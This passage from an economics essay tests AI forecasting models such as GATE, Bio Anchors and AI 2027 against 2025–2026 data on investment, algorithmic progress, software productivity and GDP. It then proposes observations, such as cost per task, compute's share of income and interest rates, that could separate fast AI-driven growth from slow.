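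The revenue relation is less accurate. At 10x for every 15 points, $65 billion in mid-2026 implies $6.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, and OpenAI's was about $13 billion. Revenue at whichever company was ahead therefore rose about fivefold in a year, so the 10x figure fits Anthropic's growth better.

Kwa thinks a full test of his model on earlier data is probably impossible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Models with strong feedback from automated research could therefore fit the data from those years as well as models with none.

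## Checking a projection against the record

A projection that runs to 2040 also implies values for 2025 and 2026, which a forecaster can already compare with what happened. In a coupled model, the forecaster has to check one link at a time. If investment falls far short of the model's path, slow GDP growth in the same years is no evidence against the model's production function, because the economy never had the compute that the model assumed. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's assumptions and parameter values. When an early link fails, the forecaster can replace its output with the recorded value, run the model again and use the new result to test the next link.

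### Investment and compute

With its default settings, *GATE* projects immediate AI investment of 20 per cent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Actual spending is much lower. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that US investment in data centres and their computing and communications equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of US GDP. Some of this would have happened without AI, so he also measures how far spending exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. The excess appeared in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

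The table shows the excess as a share of world GDP, taken to be $110 trillion. The 2025 value assumes that spending rose in a straight line. The 2027 value is hypothetical and assumes that the excess keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year.

| US spending above trend | Share of US GDP | Share of world product |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average (interpolated) | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
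| End of 2026, on its current path | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| End of 2027, what-if case | 2.1% | 0.6% |

These figures exclude other countries, but even twice the full $840 billion would be only 1.5 per cent of world product. That is less than a tenth of GATE's default, so the planner's path fails this test.

GATE's qualitative prediction that investment would shift from ordinary capital to compute has done better. US private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, and spending on factory construction fell 22 per cent in a year. Higher interest rates or the end of an earlier factory boom could also explain part of these declines, so the match is only suggestive.

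Davidson's spending path was much closer to the record. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasts were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but they assumed algorithms would improve 1.3x a year, and in the data they improved 3x. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6x a year, compared with 10.7x in the data. Over five years, the forecast rate gives a 600-fold increase and the rate in the data gives a 140,000-fold increase. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts also left out the lengthening of training runs.

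Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match an older model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on transformative AI. That adjustment explains roughly a third of the amount by which she underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of test, since matching an old image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

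Spending is better documented than algorithmic progress, because companies publish budgets, while the figure of 3x a year for algorithms is only one of several disputed estimates. A later check could therefore find a larger or smaller error.

### Scoring capability forecasts

AI 2027 is unusually easy to grade because its predictions have numbers and dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 100 per cent means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 per cent, so it rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount.

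Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. AI also sped up research on algorithms less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

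The 65 per cent is an average over categories. The mean of all 15 individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on pace. The chips arrived roughly on time but the capabilities were late, which matters for any forecast that starts from compute. The largest training run may also have been behind pace. The forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but they were very unsure.

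In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, using 75 per cent as its working figure. The rise from 65 per cent does not show that AI progress sped up, because the project had dropped some compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which were among the worst in the first grading. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant even when AI does much more of the research, an assumption that the 2025 data cannot test.

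In a survey of predictions for 2025, other forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, but overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year, predicting 88 per cent when it was 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much in response to the overshoot. It also finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, so the same results are stronger evidence against their views.

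Forecasts for 2026 have so far proved too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January. She had given five of them an 80 per cent chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five a 20 per cent chance. If her probabilities were right, about five should come true by then and about three by mid-August, when she counted roughly four. AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, finished a Pokémon game, probably produced a passable visual novel, and proved new theorems good enough, in her view, for a top journal, but none had planned a wedding.

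Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted. On this count, the difference is one prediction out of ten, and she judged several of the ten with help from AI models. She also notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Her forecast of time horizons already looked too conservative by March, which is better evidence of fast progress because METR measures time horizons separately.

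### What data centres have added to GDP

Spending on AI raises GDP before any AI does useful work. To find out by how much, Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He simulated the economy with and without the data-centre spending above trend, assuming that companies import 75 per cent of what they buy. The share is about 90 per cent for computers and 10 per cent for construction. Since GDP counts only domestic production, the direct effect is approximately

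$$1.3\% \times 0.25 \approx 0.3\%$$

The full simulation also gives an effect on GDP of 0.3 per cent, with unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower. Adding the gains in AI-related share prices, which lead households to spend more, doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6 per cent and lowers unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

This is an effect on demand, because building a data centre adds just as much to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Productivity concerns supply, or how much the economy can produce with the same workers and equipment, and productivity gains can last after construction stops. Furman leaves AI's effect on productivity out of the simulation, so his 0.3 per cent cannot be used to test Acemoglu's forecast or the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The demand effect is also limited because the US economy was already near full employment. The Federal Reserve responds to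 extra demand by raising interest rates, which reduces spending on housing and other investment.

GATE covers the whole world, so a check against it has to treat imports differently. A server that an American company buys from Taiwan adds to world output but not to US GDP. The direct contribution to world output is therefore closer to the full 0.4 per cent in the table, less any other production the spending displaces.

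If the building boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth in Furman's simulation would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. A forecaster could easily mistake the lower growth for evidence that AI had failed to raise productivity, and could just as easily mistake the higher growth during the boom for evidence that AI had raised it.

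### From more code to more software

Studies of companies and individual workers can detect productivity gains earlier than national statistics. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes added to the product after colleagues review them.

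The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI did not change.

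Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company got close to its target in the tenth month, although the estimate with the strictest controls is 1.5x, not 2x. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But the company paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experiments, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

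Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through to finished software. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to autonomous agents.

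| Measure of output | After adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate all these figures. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Such a bias would not easily explain why the gains shrink steadily towards the finished product. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work.

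An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of −3 in GATE, where the default is −0.65. Automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 1.8 at a ρ of −3, instead of 3.1 at the default, if capital is fixed and displaced workers move to other tasks. The 0.25 estimate covers successive stages of making one product, so it may be too low for tasks across the economy, where customers can switch to other products. But it is one of the few estimates based on work that AI has changed.

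Demand for the extra software is weaker still. The number of new apps rose in several of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

National productivity figures have so far added little to this evidence. Furman believes AI has begun to raise US productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable and not large. The software results show why the signs are hard to see. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem, GDP would rise by about 0.5 per cent in total if all software developers gained as much as the adopters did, measured by releases. Measuring the gain at the coding stage, by commits, would give 2 per cent, which is four times too high if releases are the right measure.

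### Observations that would separate fast from slow

The cost of AI per completed task could give the earliest signal, because companies could report it every quarter. If *c* is the computing cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *q* the share of attempts that pass, each completed task costs

$$\frac{c+v}{q}$$

In an invented example, an attempt costs $2 in computing and $20 in a reviewer's time, and 60 per cent of attempts pass, so a completed task costs about $37. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $34. If checking takes half as long and 90 per cent of attempts pass, it falls to $13, even with computing at its old price. GATE counts only the computing cost of a digital worker, so the fast growth it projects requires the reviewing cost *v* to fall nearly as quickly as the computing cost *c*. There is some evidence for this from the company that He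 and colleagues studied, where automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did.

Compute's share of income is a slower but broader test. The next table shows the share of all income that would pay for digital workers under GATE's production function with its default ρ.

| Share of tasks AI performs | Digital worker costs as much as a person | One tenth as much | One hundredth as much |
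|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 39% | 25% | 13% |

AI services could earn 4 per cent of world product by doing 30 per cent of tasks very cheaply or about 6 per cent at a high cost, so this test also requires the cost per task. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about 0.1 per cent of world product. If all AI services were still earning less than 1 per cent in 2030, AI could hardly be doing 30 per cent of the world's tasks at any of these costs. Spending on data centres cannot replace revenue in this test, because it reflects what investors expect AI to earn.

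Real interest rates could in principle respond years before growth does, but a modest chance of explosive growth would hardly show in them. Consider a bond that makes one inflation-protected payment in 30 years. If explosive growth starts in ten years and pushes required returns to almost 50 per cent, as under GATE's planner, that payment is worth almost nothing today. If investors give the explosion a probability *p*, the bond loses roughly that fraction of its value, and its yearly yield rises by

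$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{30}$$

This is 0.2 percentage points for a probability of 5 per cent, 0.7 points for 20 per cent and 2.3 points for 50 per cent. Low real rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely, but they are compatible with a 5 per cent chance of it. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, since in Furman's simulation rates rise simply because data centres add to demand. People who fear losing their wages to AI may also save more, which would push rates down.

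Productivity growth is the most direct test of the economic half of the model, but it can take the longest. Suppose that annual growth varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. An extra *x* points a year then reaches two standard errors after about (2/*x*)² years. An effect of 3 points would stand out within a year, while Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take about nine years and Acemoglu's 0.07 more than 800. A fast takeoff can therefore show up in productivity data soon after it starts, but the data may never be enough to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from no effect. A building boom can also raise output per worker for a while, because workers have more equipment and companies are busier.

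### Why modest growth fits both kinds of model

In models that predict fast growth, growth usually starts slowly because the first tasks to be automated add less to output than the last ones, and slow adoption delays the effect further. The next example compares an economy in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth every year with one in which its contribution starts at 0.1 percentage points and doubles every year.

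| Year | Steady contribution to growth | Doubling contribution to growth | Total gain in GDP, steady | Total gain in GDP, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 2.1% | 12.7% |

After four years, GDP differs by 0.3 per cent, no more than the data-centre boom has added through demand alone. Three years later, the difference is over 10 per cent.

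Some models make identical predictions at first. Under the uncertainty option in *GATE*, for example, the possible automation functions start out the same. The planner in the model can tell them apart as soon as they diverge, because it sees the exact share of tasks that AI can perform. No statistical agency publishes that share, so real forecasters would take longer to tell them apart.

Modest growth can still rule out particular runs. GATE's default run projects growth of 23 per cent in 2027, so modest growth that year would refute it. In the run with the highest compute requirement, growth takes about ten years to reach 10 per cent, so modest growth until 2030 would not be evidence against it.
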